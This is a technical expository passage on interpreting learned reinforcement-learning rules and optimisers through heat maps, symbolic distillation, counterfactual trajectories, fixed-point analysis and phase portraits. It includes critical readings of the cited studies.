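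A − (A/r) × tanh²(log(r)A/β) = −1 + 2 × 0.672 = 0.34

The slope is positive even though the advantage is negative, and this combination is rollback. For a good action with r above 1, the slope is A divided by cosh²((r − 1)A/α). The table compares some values with PPO's at ε = 0.2.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | Slope under PPO | Slope under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.79 |
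| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

When an action's probability has doubled, an advantage of 3 produces a weaker push than an advantage of 1. The curves for different advantages therefore cross, as they do in LPO's plots.

To test the formula, Lu and colleagues trained agents with PPO, LPO and DPO on a range of simulated robots, with 10 seeds for each. DPO matched LPO, and both beat PPO in most environments, even though Ant was the only one of these environments used in the discovery and the other training settings had been chosen for PPO. They also repeated the comparison on simplified Atari games, which are very unlike walking tasks.

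### How far the reading holds

The comparison is strong evidence that the formula captures enough of LPO to account for its advantage over PPO. An agent apparently does not need the rest of the network on these tasks. The comparison is weaker evidence that the formula and the network are the same function, because different rules can produce similar scores, which is also why near-equal scores did not settle the cut-off in the secretary problem.

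DPO's formula does not quite fit the verbal description of LPO, in which LPO reduces the probability of a bad action until r is about 1 − ε and then holds it there. The formula contains no ε, and its push changes direction at r ≈ 0.56 when the advantage is −1, at 0.70 when it is −2 and at 0.76 when it is −3. With ε at 0.2, the description would put the change at 0.8 in every case. At r = 0.7 and A = −1, DPO still discourages the action, while PPO no longer does. DPO performs as well as LPO, so the exact location of the reversal probably matters little for returns, which would also mean that returns cannot confirm the location.

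Another reason for doubt is that PPO's penalty remained inside the network throughout, so the map had an edge at 1 − ε before any learning took place. The reversal beyond that edge was not there at the start, so it must have come from training. Lu and colleagues found generally similar features when they trained on other robots.

They also trained a version from scratch, LPO-Zero. Its map has a PPO-like cut-off for negative advantages only. Both learned versions treat good and bad actions differently, but LPO-Zero clips where LPO rolls back. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the starting point, because LPO-Zero also had a larger network, trained on a mixture of robots, and trained for fewer rounds. It also performed much worse than LPO and was still improving when training stopped.

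LPO's map has a third visible feature, which Lu and colleagues left out of the formula. Near r = 1, the slope has sharp spikes for good actions that have become slightly less probable and for bad actions that have become slightly more probable. These spikes appeared consistently in LPO but not in LPO-Zero. Adding them to the formula brought no improvement, so Lu and colleagues tentatively concluded that they were mostly artefacts of how the network is parameterised. Leaving them out is reasonable when designing an algorithm, but a description of what LPO does should include them, because they are part of the learned function whether or not they help.

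A heat map gives equal space to every pair of r and A, but some pairs occur more often in training than others. Most ratios probably stay close to 1, since each batch is used for only a few small adjustments. Where pairs were rare, the function's shape had little effect on return, so the search had little basis for selecting one shape over another. Marking how often each pair occurs would show which features of the map are based on a lot of training.

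A feature may also depend on an input that the function never received. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the drift network another input, the fraction of training completed. They trained it on a simplified Space Invaders and drew the same heat map for the beginning, middle and end of training. At the beginning it resembles LPO's, with rollback for bad actions and continued encouragement for good ones. By the end the pattern has reversed, so that good actions that have become much more probable are pushed back and bad ones are discouraged without limit. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a change from optimism to pessimism.

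The new version outperformed both LPO and PPO across the robots and simplified games, though with only three seeds. So optimism accurately describes LPO, but we shouldn't infer that good update rules are optimistic in general. LPO had to use one map for all of training, which may be a compromise between what works early and what works late.

### Turning other learned functions into formulas

Lu and colleagues found their formula by studying the plot. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with symbolic distillation. A program generates many inputs, records the network's outputs, and searches for a formula that reproduces them. The search combines and mutates candidate formulas.

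Symbolic distillation worked well on the LPO networks that Goldie and colleagues had trained themselves, on Ant and on simplified Atari games. Agents trained with the distilled formulas received about as much reward as agents trained with the networks. However, the formulas are not easy to understand. The one for Ant is a quotient with nested minimums, several tanh functions and constants such as 0.19 and 0.53. Goldie and colleagues note that such constants can obscure what a formula does, and they rate the interpretability of symbolic distillation as only medium.

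The printed formula also shows that a different function can have similar success. At an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.2, its slope works out to about −0.42, compared with 0.99 for DPO, so it makes a good action less probable at that point while DPO makes it more probable. Both formulas have rollback, which starts at about r = 0.79 in the printed formula when the advantage is −1. The disagreement may arise because the two formulas imitate networks from separate training runs, or because the search matched the network's values and not its slopes. In either case, good returns did not require the kind of cautious optimism that Lu and colleagues described.

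The method worked less well with more inputs. Goldie and colleagues applied it to learned optimisers, which are networks that decide how to change each of an agent's weights during training. It worked poorly on an optimiser with 8 inputs, and on one with about 20, the search produced simple, almost constant formulas that failed badly. They did not attempt networks with memory, where a window of 20 time steps would have meant more than 380 variables. LPO therefore seems to be an unusually favourable case for both automatic search and plotting.

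Goldie and colleagues also asked a language model, o3-mini, to write drift functions as code, starting from PPO and using the scores of earlier attempts. These functions did worse than those from the other methods on the training tasks but best on new ones. Their heat maps often resembled LPO's, although the procedure didn't reward similarity to LPO. The function for Ant has both rollback and weakening encouragement, which is some evidence that the two features are useful in their own right. This resemblance also makes two similar maps poor evidence that one function was derived from the other.

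The code is much easier to check than a network. For instance, the language model's function for the simplified Atari games multiplies a non-negative factor by the advantage and replaces negative results with zero. The penalty is therefore zero for every negative advantage, and nothing limits how far training can lower the probability of a bad action. The code's comments describe this step only as enforcing non-negativity. A reader relying on them could easily miss the consequence, but two lines of algebra prove it for all inputs.

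Even when a function's code is readable, it may be unclear why the function works. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks for AI agents that discover algorithms. One loss function that an agent wrote for training language models contains a term that discourages very confident predictions and another that discourages unconfident ones. The combination did well on new tasks, but the paper calls some of the design decisions "unintuitive".

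Other discovered rules remain inside large networks. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, let a network define the whole loss, including targets for extra predictions with no assigned meaning. Agents trained with this loss matched or outperformed leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks. When Oh and colleagues later examined the extra predictions, they found information about coming events, such as large rewards and how random the policy would soon be. The rule involves too many interacting quantities to show in a single heat map.

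### Values that behaviour does not reveal

When an agent chooses actions by their scores, a plot of those scores may show why it chose a particular action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) applied this to an agent they built for a small strategy game. At each decision point, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants, which might contain enemy or friendly objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging friends.

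The agent learned six Q-values per action instead of one, with separate values for damaging and destroying each of three types of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities). A separate network estimated each value, and the agent chose the action with the highest sum. Bars on a screen showed the six values for every action. Because the agent chose by adding up these same numbers, the bars were guaranteed to reflect the basis for its choice, but they did not show how each network arrived at its number.

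After training, the agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no alternative. Yet the bars for friendly damage were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia and trace it to the training method, SARSA. SARSA corrects a score using the score of the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best score in the next state. During training, some of the agent's actions were random to let it explore, and some of these hit friendly units.

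Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent acts at random 10% of the time, one quadrant in four is always friendly, and attacking it loses 200 points. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.25 × 200, or 5 points per future decision. At the agent's discount factor of 0.9, these losses add up to 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 points if the game goes on indefinitely. Every attack on an enemy would then have a friendly-damage score of −45, even though the true figure is zero once exploration stops.

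"Paranoia" is therefore a slightly misleading name. The scores were reasonable forecasts for the policy that explored, and became wrong when the random actions stopped. They could still have harmed the agent's play, because if staying alive leads to further expected penalties, their sum favours actions that end the game sooner. One participant in the study similarly concluded that the agent came to assign a positive value to its own destruction. Retraining the agent with a method that estimates values for the final policy, and comparing its choices at low health, would test this explanation.

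Anderson and colleagues divided 124 participants, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course, into four groups. One group saw only the game. The others also saw the reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an output), or both. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's next attack and then saw what it did, with whatever explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

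People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Everyone who saw reward bars also did significantly better than everyone who did not (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps gave a marginal difference (p = 0.086). Eight participants noticed the agent's paranoia. All eight had seen reward bars, but they were a small share of those who had, so the flaw was not obvious even with the bars. The bars may also have helped by hinting at part of the expected answer, because the researchers introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score and gave a quarter of the marks for saying that the agent maximises its score.

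Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decision points and did not improve over time in any group. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At another, everyone who had only the reward bars was wrong, apparently because the agent's own health was decisive and the bars did not show this. Some participants with both explanations complained of having too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues caution that the game was very simple and that time was limited. Most participants were also experienced players of strategy games, which may have helped them.

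### Explaining a learned reward with alternative trajectories

A reward function often has too many inputs to plot as a heat map. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead shows a person two short trajectories from the same starting state, with the average reward each receives. One is part of what the agent did, and the other is something it could have done.

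In their example, a car drives straight and receives a reward of 4, while in an alternative it swerves towards the other lane and receives 2. Everything else was the same at the start, so the difference in actions caused the difference in reward. But the pair does not show which aspect of the actions was responsible. The reward may penalise swerving or closeness to the other lane, and telling these apart would require another pair, such as one in which the car swerves the other way.

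The main task is thus to choose informative pairs. Wehner and colleagues score each candidate pair on six criteria. A good pair has a large difference in reward, has trajectories that are similar, short and plausible, starts in a state where the choice matters, and adds something to the pairs already shown. They then use a tree search to look for pairs with a high weighted total. A faster method makes three deviations from the original trajectory and then follows the agent's policy again.

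The test environment was a burning building on a small grid, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 points per rescue and 1 point for each step spent using the extinguisher. An algorithm learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations by an agent trained on the true reward. The task was to explain this learned function.

Wehner and colleagues used a neural network in place of human readers for the evaluation. They trained it on 800 pairs of trajectories, described by 46 hand-made features such as the number of people saved, to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference within each pair. They then compared its predictions for new trajectories with the learned reward. Pairs from the tree search were the most informative, pairs from the faster method somewhat less so, and random pairs much less so. No correlation exceeded 0.60, so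 the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward.

The shortfall may arise because the features omit something the reward depends on, or because 800 pairs cover too few situations. The learned reward was also noisy and often gave different values to seemingly similar situations, so part of it may have no simple description. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the level of understanding, but it comes from one reward function in one environment, and the stand-in for a person was a network that can process 800 examples and 46 features at once. A person might look at ten pairs and notice two or three features. Short trajectories could matter far more to such a reader than they did in this test, where giving more weight to shortness had little or no benefit.

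## Trajectories and phase portraits

The plots discussed so far treat each decision separately. A strategy can also extend over time, as when the van's policy fills half its space early and then waits for better parcels. Researchers have to follow a run from step to step to see such a strategy, and they use three kinds of plot that are easy to confuse.

A path through the environment records quantities outside the network, such as the van's free capacity after each parcel. A recurrent network also carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next and uses it together with each new input. A hidden-state path records these numbers at each step. A phase portrait plots how much a quantity changes in one step against its current value, with no time axis, so a point above zero means that the quantity is about to rise.

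### Sorting runs into strategies

Environment paths are the easiest to collect because they require no access to the network, but the strategy still has to be inferred from the recorded runs. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, condensed such runs into short logical statements. They tested the method on a combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent has to destroy an enemy command centre. Two optional targets lie on the way, and capturing one can bring reinforcements. The most valuable target is the Starport, which provides aircraft that no enemy unit can shoot down.

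They recorded 1,000 runs from each of three agents: a hand-written expert with six known rules, a network trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that acted at random. The trained network was mediocre. It destroyed the command centre in 13% of its runs, compared with 52% for the expert and 4% for the random agent. The analysis had four steps:

1. A program described every time step with 51 hand-chosen features, such as whether enemy units were defending the command centre.
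2. It summarised each run as a long list of numbers, which recorded how often each situation occurred and which actions tended to follow which.
3. A clustering algorithm grouped runs with similar lists. A standard score favoured four clusters for the expert and four for the trained network.
4. For each cluster, a search looked for formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about order in time, that distinguished its runs from the random agent's.

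The formulas came from two templates. One states that at some point condition C holds, and that the agent then does A for at least a given share of the next few steps. The other states that the agent does A for at least a given share of the time until G becomes true. The shares are necessary because a formula that demanded an action at every step would fail for an agent that takes it 95% of the time. If a share p of the cluster's runs and a share q of the random runs satisfy a formula, its score is

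p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

provided that p is at least q. In one of the expert's clusters, 72% of runs destroyed the command centre, compared with 4% of random runs, which gives a score of about 1.7.

The expert's rules are known, so the results can be checked against them, and they match well. In one cluster, the formulas describe aircraft attacking the command centre while the ground units do nothing, as the rules prescribe. The test was fairly easy, though, because Sequeira and colleagues had used the expert's policy to help choose the features. All four expert clusters came from a single list of rules, and the runs differed largely because the scenarios did, with the route open or blocked and the Starport present or absent. A cluster therefore reflects both the situation and the policy's response to it, which weakens the paper's suggestion that the number of clusters is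 a good indication of the number of different strategies.

The first template is also weaker than its "if C, then A" wording suggests. "At some point" means that one occurrence per run is enough, so the formula is a description claim, not a rule. In the trained network's largest cluster, 79% of runs satisfied a formula in which ground units target the command centre for at least one step when no enemy Hellions (a type of vehicle) are present. Sequeira and colleagues interpret this as an attack that follows the Hellions' defeat, but the game drew two types of defender from a list of three, so a third of the scenarios would have had no Hellions to begin with.

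They noticed that the units in this cluster often wandered around the centre of the map, and attributed this to indecision, reasoning that a learned purpose would have shown up in a formula. This reasoning holds only if the features and templates could express every purpose. None of the 51 features records whether a unit is within range of enemy guns, so a policy of staying just out of range could easily look like wandering.

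The trained network's four clusters contained 535, 158, 2 and 205 runs. Sequeira and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret the cluster of two, but their table of formulas probably swaps the labels of the last two clusters. The formulas under the two-run label include some that 96% and 85% of runs satisfy, which is impossible with two runs. Under the 205-run label, every rate is exactly 50% or 100%, and every run destroys both optional targets, although only about 5% of the network's 1,000 runs did so. Sequeira and colleagues interpret the formulas under the 205-run label as a tactic of capturing an optional target and then approaching the command centre, but if the labels are swapped, only two runs support that interpretation.

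### How the choice of runs changes the strategy

Any method of this kind compares one set of runs with another, and the comparison set can make a policy appear to have a strategy it doesn't have. Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, looked for the events that lead up to a chosen outcome in three simple games. In one, the player explores a dungeon, collects a key to unlock a door, and can kill monsters with a gun or a sword.

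To find strategies for killing a monster, the method takes 100 runs in which a trained agent kills one and 100 in which a random agent does not. It assigns each event a likelihood, usually the share of successful runs that contain it minus the share of unsuccessful runs that do, and discards events below 0.1. It then uses an algorithm designed to compare DNA sequences to find shared events that occur in the same order across successful runs.

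Over 50 repetitions, the method found "collect gun, kill a monster" and "collect sword, kill a monster" 98% of the time. It also found "collect key, kill a monster" 88% of the time, although the key is no use against monsters. This is probably because the trained agent had learned to collect keys, which earn points, and the random agent had not. Comparing the trained agent's runs that included a kill with its runs that didn't would remove much of this effect. A direct test would be to intervene, for example by removing the key from the dungeon and counting the kills.

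Small samples made the problem worse. With 10 runs on each side, the key's likelihood averaged 0.75 and varied between 0.1 and 1 across repetitions, while with 50 or more it averaged about 0.2. With 20 runs, one of the two most frequent strategies for unlocking the door was "collect sword, unlock door", which leaves out the key.

The length of the runs also matters. In Pacman, the player can kill a ghost only after collecting a power-up. The random agent's unsuccessful runs were so long that they all included a power-up, which would have given this necessary event a likelihood of zero. Vadakattu and colleagues therefore cut the unsuccessful runs to the same range of lengths as the successful ones.

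Even when runs are well chosen, a path through the environment shows only movement. For instance, a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban sometimes paces in cycles, and the path alone does not show whether it is stuck or using the time to compute.

### The hidden state of a learned optimiser

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) followed the hidden states of learned optimisers. Such an optimiser resembles a policy, with a gradient as its observation and a change to one of another model's weights as its action. (The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases.) The same small recurrent network handles every weight separately, and its only input is that weight's gradient. At step k, it updates its hidden state h and then the weight x:

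h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w · h(k+1)

Here g is the gradient, F is the learned update of the hidden state, and w is a list of learned output weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained F and w by gradient descent, not reinforcement learning, to minimise the average loss over a whole optimisation run. They trained a separate optimiser for each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems, whose loss surfaces are simple bowls;
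- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two parameters and a curved valley;
- training a classifier with 8,577 weights on "two moons", a toy data set that no straight line can separate;
- training an image classifier with 82,250 weights on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where each gradient comes from 100 images and is therefore noisy.

On all four tasks, the learned optimiser had a lower average loss than three standard methods (momentum, RMSProp and Adam), each tuned over 2,500 settings. The average favours fast early progress, and on linear regression momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run.

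Maheswaranathan and colleagues show what an optimiser does at a given moment by plotting its update function, which is the change in the weight against the gradient with the hidden state held fixed. The plot works like a decision-rule plot, and each standard method has a recognisable shape. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the whole line up or down depending on past gradients, and RMSProp changes its steepness.

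In three of the tasks, the learned optimisers' update functions flatten for large gradients. Whether this matters depends on how often large gradients occur, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot the distribution of gradients alongside each function. On linear regression nearly all gradients fall in the straight part of the function, while on Rosenbrock a small fraction fall outside it. On MNIST the function bends back, so the largest gradients produce smaller changes than moderate ones. The bend appeared with several random seeds, and its purpose is unknown.

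### Fixed points and memory

An update function applies to a single hidden state. To understand how the state moves, Maheswaranathan and colleagues look for fixed points, which are states that do not change under a constant input. They choose a gradient g, usually zero, and search numerically for states h* where F(h*, g) is almost equal to h*.

Close to a fixed point, a smooth function is almost linear. The state's next displacement from h* is then approximately a matrix, the Jacobian, times its present displacement, plus a term proportional to the gradient. The Jacobian records how strongly a small change in each unit affects every unit one step later. Along certain directions, its eigenvectors, the matrix only multiplies a displacement by a number, the eigenvalue. If v is the displacement along one of these directions,

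v(k+1) = β v(k) + α g(k)

up to a constant. This is the formula for momentum, which adds a fading record of past gradients to each new one. The eigenvalue β determines how fast the record fades, and α acts as a learning rate.

Suppose β is 0.9 and a gradient adds 1 to v, after which all gradients are zero. The gradient's contribution to v is 1 at first, then 0.9, then 0.81, and after ten steps it is 0.35. These values sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the gradient has the same total effect as if it had acted at full strength for ten steps and then vanished. In this sense, an eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a memory of about ten steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives two steps, 0.99 gives a hundred, and with an eigenvalue of 1 the contribution never fades.

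In the optimisers for the first three tasks, every hidden-state path converged to a single fixed point, where one or two eigenvalues dominated. Moving the state along the dominant direction shifted the update function up or down, as momentum would. On MNIST, the paths ended at different points along a line of fixed points, and several directions behaved like momentum with different memory lengths.

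The most convincing evidence comes from a less-trained optimiser for linear regression that performed only as well as momentum. It had one dominant direction, whose β and α matched the best settings for ordinary momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could also derive those settings analytically. When they ran the dynamics along that direction alone, the result was almost identical to that of the full network. With more training the optimiser overtook momentum, but they did not rebuild any of the better optimisers in this way, and they write that they still lack a complete picture of how the mechanisms fit together.

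### Away from the fixed point

The linear account fails far from the fixed point because the outputs of the network's units level off. In an invented network with one unit, let h be the unit's current value and tanh(0.9h) its next value. At h = 0.1, the linear formula, 0.9h, and the true value both give 0.090. At h = 1, the formula gives 0.90 but the true value is 0.72. A small change in h there shrinks to 44% of its size in one step instead of 90%, so the ten-step memory applies only near zero.

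This limit matters for learned optimisers because their state approaches the fixed point as optimisation settles down, while much of the loss they were trained to reduce comes earlier. Two of the mechanisms in the study depend on states further from that point. On linear regression and MNIST, the state follows a set path even when every gradient is zero. The slope of the update function rises and then falls along this path, which gives the optimiser a built-in learning-rate schedule.

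The other mechanism appears when the gradient stays at a value other than zero. Each gradient value has its own fixed point, and for the first three tasks these points form an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients pulls the state towards one end of the S, where the update function is flatter, so the learning rate falls. RMSProp also reduces the learning rate after large gradients, but by dividing by a running average of their size. Someone who saw only the weight changes could easily confuse the two mechanisms.

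A recurrent network can be simplified by linearising it or by fitting a nonlinear model with far fewer variables than the full network. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, fit such nonlinear models on curved surfaces that are tangent to the linear directions at a fixed point and bend away from them further out.

### What a flat picture can hide

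A hidden state may have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, so researchers usually draw its path in two or three. They choose the directions by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds those along which the recorded states vary most. A direction with little variation can still have a large effect on the output. For example, a state might have three units, two of which swing between −1 and 1 but have no influence on the output, while the third varies by only 0.01 but has an output weight of 100. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show the first two units and omit the third. Two states that overlap in the plot may therefore lead to different actions.

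PCA can also make random motion look structured. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. Plotted on pairs of principal components, the walk traces smooth, looping Lissajous curves with regular turning points. A random walk also looks low-dimensional. According to *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), the first five components of a very high-dimensional walk contain about 89% of its variance, even though it moves equally in every direction. This happens because each position includes all the earlier steps, so neighbouring positions are similar. Taking only widely spaced points from the walk can reveal its true dimension.

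Some researchers now check whether the apparent structure in a trajectory is an artifact. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression in language models, compares each path with a random path that has the same step sizes in shuffled order. For the smaller models, random-walk geometry could account for most of the paths' apparent simplicity. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats a trend in its PCA plot as meaningful only because separate measurements of the loss agree with it.

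The main findings of Maheswaranathan and colleagues are fairly safe from this problem, since they calculated the fixed points and eigenvalues in the full state space and used PCA only to draw them. A finding about MNIST is less safe. When they averaged the paths for each layer and each type of weight, the averages separated in the plot, and the bias weights (constants added to a unit's input) had much lower learning rates than the others. These differences may reflect gradient size rather than layer or weight type as such, because the optimiser's only input is the gradient, and bias gradients were on average much larger in the later layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that the finding is "correlative, not causal". Rescaling the bias gradients to the size of the others and checking whether the paths still separate would help to show whether gradient size is the cause.

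### Phase portraits of animal and human choices

With only one or two variables, no projection is needed. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, took advantage of this by training very small recurrent networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people. They used eight existing data sets from six tasks. In each task, the subject has to learn which option currently gives the most reward.

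| Task | How it works | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | Two options, whose chances of reward swap without warning | 2 monkeys, 10 mice |
| Two-stage | Each option usually leads to one of two places and sometimes to the other; the places' chances of reward change | 4 rats, 10 mice |
| Transition-reversal two-stage | As above, but the usual destinations also swap | 17 mice |
| Three-armed reversal | Three options, and the best one changes | 1,010 people |
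| Four-armed bandit | Four options with slowly drifting payoffs | 918 people |
| Original two-stage | A further choice at each of the two places | 1,961 people |

The competitors were more than 30 standard cognitive models for the animal tasks and more than 10 for the human ones. Some update an option's value directly from its rewards (model-free learning). Others work out the value from where the option leads (model-based learning), or calculate the probability that each option is currently the good one (Bayesian inference). Ji-An and colleagues compared models that carry the same number of changing variables from one trial to the next.

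The networks predicted held-out choices better than every standard model with the same number of variables, though some of the improvements were small. In the animal tasks, networks with two to four units predicted as well as larger ones, while modelling people's choices took 5 to 20 units. The networks have far more adjustable weights than standard models have parameters: about 40 to 80 for one or two units, compared with 2 to 10. Testing on held-out trials guards against overfitting, but fitting the extra weights requires more data. An animal's network needed 500 to 3,000 trials before it outperformed the standard models. People had completed only 150 to 200 trials each, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a larger network on everyone's data and then trained a small network for each person to imitate it.

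To draw a phase portrait, they convert the choice probabilities into a logit, L = ln(P(A₁)/P(A₂)). It is zero when the subject is indifferent and positive when A₁ is more likely. The vertical axis shows the change in L by the next trial, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome. A simple model-free learner produces straight lines:

ΔL = α(L* − L)

With α = 0.2 and L* = 3 after a rewarded A₁, the preference changes by +0.6 if it starts at 0 (indifference), by +1.2 if it starts at −3, and not at all if it starts at 3. Plotted against the starting preference, the change is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate, α. The line crosses zero at L*, the preference that many such trials in a row would produce.

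The standard models predict different phase portraits. Suppose the better option is rewarded 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. A Bayesian learner draws the same inference from an unrewarded choice of A₁ as from a rewarded choice of A₂, since each outcome has a 30% chance if A₁ is the better option and a 70% chance if it is the worse. The curves for these two outcomes therefore coincide. In a model-free learner, an unrewarded choice moves the preference towards indifference, whichever option it chose.

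The one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices looked more like the model-free learner. Failures moved its preference towards indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But it had features that no standard model has. Its lines were curved, which means the learning rate depended on the current preference. The lines for the two unrewarded choices separated when the preference was strong, so the option the monkey had just taken mattered even without a reward. The lines for the two rewarded choices crossed zero at unequal distances from indifference, which indicates a bias towards one option.

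### Testing the new signatures

A phase portrait of a two-unit network suggested a simple rule that Ji-An and colleagues could test. After a failure, the chosen option's value moved towards the other option's value, not towards zero. Suppose a monkey values A₁ at 0.3 and A₂ at 0.8, chooses A₁ and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.2, an ordinary learner lowers the value of A₁ to 0.24. Under the new rule, it rises to 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4, which seems odd for an option that has just failed.

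Ji-An and colleagues added the rule to a standard model-free learner. The revised learner predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with ordinary forgetting and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that the rule captures something in the behaviour, because the revised learner has few parameters and none of the network's other flexibility. Predicting the choices of new animals would be a stronger test, since the study used only existing data and the rule came from the same choices it was used to predict.

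As another check, they trained a classifier to distinguish choices simulated by the fitted networks from choices simulated by standard models, then applied it to the real choices. Because the classifier can only pick one of the two, it can show which kind of model the subject resembles more, but not whether the resemblance is close.

In the two-stage task, networks fitted to several rats and mice moved towards indifference after a reward that followed a rare transition, which none of the standard models did. The effect was stronger in animals that performed better (a correlation of 0.62), so it is less likely to be an accident of fitting, but the correlation does not show that the effect improves performance.

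### The fitted network is itself a model

Strictly, these portraits describe the fitted networks, not the monkeys. How closely a network must match the animal it stands in for is a separate problem. Ji-An and colleagues tested whether the method recovers a known answer by fitting networks to the choices of simulated model-free and Bayesian learners. The networks predicted those choices as well as the true models did, and the best network had the right number of variables. This supports using the method on subjects who resemble those learners.

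Real subjects may have variables that the fit misses because they change very slowly or affect few of the recorded choices, so a result of "two variables" counts only those the data could reveal. The network's design also limits the curves it can produce. In the animal tasks, ordinary one-unit networks predicted worse than a version with separate weights for each combination of choice and outcome, and Ji-An and colleagues used that version for their one-variable results.

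What a network is trained to imitate also matters. *Setting Up for Failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) studied a memory task in which people see several coloured items and sometimes report the colour of the wrong one. A network trained to do the task well did not make this error, even with extra noise. Networks trained on realistic errors did make it, and their internal activity resembled recordings from macaques. The training data came from a hand-tuned statistical model of such errors, not directly from people. Radmard and colleagues present the networks' mechanism for these errors as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

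Researchers can also draw phase portraits directly from an artificial agent, without first fitting another network to its behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 48-unit recurrent network by reinforcement learning on the two-stage task. Its weights stay fixed while it performs the task, so it has to keep track of the better option in its hidden state. It earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.68 for perfect knowledge. Earlier researchers had concluded that such agents use model-based learning, based on how often the agents repeat a choice and on signals that resemble prediction errors, but this network's phase portrait looked like that of a Bayesian learner.

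The match was not exact. In a one-variable Bayesian model, the present preference and the latest outcome determine the next preference, so each outcome has a single curve. The agent's points formed several parallel curves, so the same preference and outcome could lead to different changes. The agent's hidden state therefore contained some information about its history that its current preference did not show.

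## Different rules that produce the same observed behaviour

As long as every parcel weighed 10 kg, the rules "more than 2 euros per kilogram" and "more than 20 euros" led the van to make the same choices. Kong and colleagues' AdWords curves had a similar problem, since three different balancing rules coincide when every rival has spent half its budget. More generally, behaviour cannot distinguish between rules that agree in every situation observed.

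### The argument and its scope

1. Watching a policy run reveals its actions only in the states it visits.
2. Many rules prescribe exactly those actions in those states.
3. These rules can prescribe different actions in other states.
4. Therefore, the observed behaviour does not by itself select one of the rules.

The record leaves an enormous number of rules possible. Suppose the van's policy has been observed in 10,000 different situations and another 1,000 are possible. If there are two actions available in each situation, 2^1,000 (a 302-digit number) deterministic rules match the record perfectly.

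The argument fails if observers can see what the policy does in every state, as they can for Kong and colleagues' simplest secretary-problem network with a queue of 100. Even then, the behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism that produces it, and often doesn't reveal the goal either, because many rewards favour the same behaviour. Most interesting policies have far too many possible states to observe them all, such as the roughly 10^172 in Go.

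Most of the rules that fit the record are absurd, such as one that follows the 2-euro threshold except for parcels of exactly 7.31 kg. People dismiss these rules without testing them, but their reasons must come from outside the record.

Simplicity is one such ground, because a short rule that fits thousands of decisions is less likely to fit by luck than a long one with many exceptions. But simplicity can favour the wrong rule. If the record contains only 10 kg parcels, "more than 20 euros" is simpler than the ratio rule, since it uses one input and no division, but it is false if the network responds to the ratio. Simplicity also depends on the language in which the rules are written. "Fee minus twice the weight is positive" is one line of arithmetic, but a decision tree that can only compare one input at a time with a constant needs many splits to approximate it.

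Knowing how a policy was trained rarely identifies its rule, but it can show where two rules could differ without affecting reward. If all the training parcels weighed 10 kg, nothing in training favoured the ratio over the fee, so testing parcels of other weights could help distinguish the two rules. The same reasoning would have suggested moving the coin in CoinRun before anyone saw the agent fail.

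The remaining reply, and the best one, is to run an experiment, such as offering the van's policy the 30 kg parcel for 45 euros. But an experiment can only distinguish between rules that would produce different behaviour in it, and someone has to think of the alternative rules or have a method of searching for them.

### How much a long run of agreement proves

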